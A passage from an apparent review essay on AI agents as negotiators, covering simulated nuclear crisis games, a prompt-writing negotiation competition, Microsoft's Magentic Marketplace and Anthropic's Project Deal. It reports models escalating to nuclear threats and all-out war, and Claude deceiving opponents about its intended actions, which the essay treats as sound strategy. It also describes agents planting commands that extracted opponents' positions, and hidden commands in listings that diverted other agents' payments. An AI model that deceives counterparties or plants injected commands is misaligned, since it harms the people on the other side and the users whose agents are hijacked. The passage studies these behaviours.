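| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

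Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. If it wanted only to win, this was a serious mistake. But in its written reasoning it also aimed to avoid nuclear war, and a player with both aims can behave this way without being inconsistent. Suppose GPT-5.2 counts a defeat as a loss of 100 and a nuclear strike that would secure victory as a loss of 60. It should hold back as long as it sees more than a 40 per cent chance of recovering by other means, and strike on the last turn, when that chance is zero.

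Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a strong but limited reluctance to escalate, and admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The games also can't show that the deadline itself made the difference, because the scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. In one deadline scenario, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". In another, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, the only time a model did so in the tournament. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

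The clearest mistakes came from the players who were ahead. An ideal player reasons backwards from the last turn, when a losing opponent has nothing left to lose and will try almost anything. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and expected a nuclear test at most. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. In an open-ended game that reached turn 40, Claude was the losing player. It described its own position as catastrophic, escalated straight to the same threat and won. Players need this kind of backward reasoning to follow the strategies in Rubinstein's model, and here the leading player lost a game it was about to win because it didn't reason this way.

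GPT-5.2 also took a risk that doesn't fit its apparent goals. In the simulation, accidents had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising any nuclear-level action by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out war this way, once from the rung just below it, where any accident would have led to all-out war. Payne reads its refusal to choose the top rung as a real constraint left by training. That may be so, but a player that feared all-out war and knew these odds would have stayed further from the top rung.

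Other departures harmed only the opponent. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. This deception helped Claude, and an ideal bargainer with the same goals might well have done the same. Its opponents made the mistake of not adjusting, even though they could see the record of its past announcements and actions.

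The study can't show whether stronger models come closer to the ideal, because it tested only three models, each from a different company. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4, had the best overall record and made the most accurate predictions. The players' dispositions mattered a great deal. In the scenario about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

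### Warm agents and tough ones

Payne wrote the roles for the crisis games. In commercial negotiations, the person an agent works for will write its instructions, which could make the same model bargain in many different ways. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition to find out which instructions work. The 253 contestants wrote prompts for agents, which then met each other in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition did not test whether stronger models do better.

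Another model rated each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall. When they reached a deal, though, they got less from it than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made, but those deals created less combined value for the two sides.

This is the same trade-off as in Nash's demand game. Suppose a tough agent gets 60 from each deal but reaches a deal in only half of its negotiations, while a warm agent gets 45 and reaches a deal in 80 per cent. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the tough agent averages 30 and the warm one 36. The tough agent would need to reach a deal in more than 60 per cent of its negotiations to average more than the warm one.

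An ideal bargainer that cared only about the terms would respond to an offer the same way however politely it was worded. GPT-4o-mini seemed to be won over by friendliness, but this may not show that it falls short of that standard, because the warm agents also settled for less. Their opponents may have been responding to better offers rather than good manners. To tell which, researchers would have to put identical offers in warm and cold language.

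The agent that claimed the most value in the competition planted commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then used what it learned to press for better terms. An ideal bargainer reveals private information only when it gains by doing so, but the opponents revealed theirs without gaining anything. Using the trick wasn't itself irrational. It hurt only its opponents, except that the competition also scored agents on the impression they left, and this agent finished in the bottom 4 per cent on that measure.

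The agent with the best combined score used no such trick. Its instructions were to reason at length, before negotiating, about its own priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. Extra reasoning had made no consistent difference when Aharon and colleagues had models divide disks with students. But a lease, unlike the disks, has terms that matter more to one side than the other, so an agent that thinks about both sides' priorities can find trades that help both.

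### A market with a known best choice

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting built by Microsoft researchers in which agents talk freely but the best result is still known. Agents acting for customers search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents, and place orders. An order is worth twice the average price of its items if it includes everything the customer asked for, and nothing otherwise. If the items together cost $20 on average, a customer who gets all of them for $17 gains $23, and one who pays $17 for an order with something missing loses $17. An ideal agent finds the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

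When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the ideal. The agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and choose from the results, though most of the commercial models still beat a hypothetical shopper who knew every price but not which businesses had features such as outdoor seating.

Giving the agents more choice made them do worse still. An ideal buyer can't lose by seeing a longer list, provided that reading it is free, because it can ignore the extra names. Yet when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The older GPT-4o was the least affected, so newer models were not closer to the ideal here. (The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look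 worse than it is.)

All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model and the market. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models tested, accepted it every time in some conditions. This is sensible if waiting has serious drawbacks or if all offers are alike, and at least in the related test of search rankings, the competing businesses were identical. But an agent that doesn't wait can't know whether the offers are alike. Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12. A buyer who takes the first offer will pay $10 on average, while one who waits for three offers and takes the lowest will pay $9.

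This habit hurts the agent's own customer, and it could do more harm once other agents learn about it. A seller who knows that the first reply usually wins has reason to answer quickly and much less reason to offer a good price. In a dispute, a party that settles for the first tolerable proposal would give its opponent a similar advantage. In bargaining theory, whoever can commit first has an advantage, but these sellers gained one without committing to anything.

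Stronger models were clearly better at resisting manipulation. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Similarly, in the contract negotiations in *GENSTRAT*, the models that accepted deals worse than no deal were mostly the weaker ones. As models grow more capable, they seem to stop making these mistakes sooner than they stop habitually taking the first offer.

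### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and each employee got a budget of $100. The agents then haggled on the company's Slack for a week with no human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners exchanged the goods.

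Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, and participants carried out the deals from only one run. Every agent in that run was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison between strong and weak agents therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, although the items and their owners' wishes were real.

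Opus got better terms than Haiku as both buyer and seller. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

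The price differences fit the results from *GENSTRAT*, where better players also tended to earn more from their contracts, but they don't show that Opus is close to an ideal bargainer. Opus's gains on price came entirely at the other side's expense, whereas an ideal pair of agents would make every trade that left both owners better off. Nobody can count those trades from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes. One agent may have haggled well, but it bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

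Instructions to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. Sellers who asked for this did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. The prompt mattered a great deal in the competition, but the contestants there had written and tested detailed strategies, while the employees had mentioned a preferred style in a short conversation. With 69 people, Anthropic could also easily have missed a modest effect. The market was friendly too. The traders were colleagues with small sums at stake, and an agent that failed to agree could try somebody else, which two parties in a dispute over territory can't do.

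People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as just as fair as those made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in three.

The first premise of the convergence argument relies on somebody noticing and correcting an agent's costly weaknesses, but a person whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic knew only because it had run the same market several times with different models. Developers can run such tests too, but only for negotiations that are practical to repeat.
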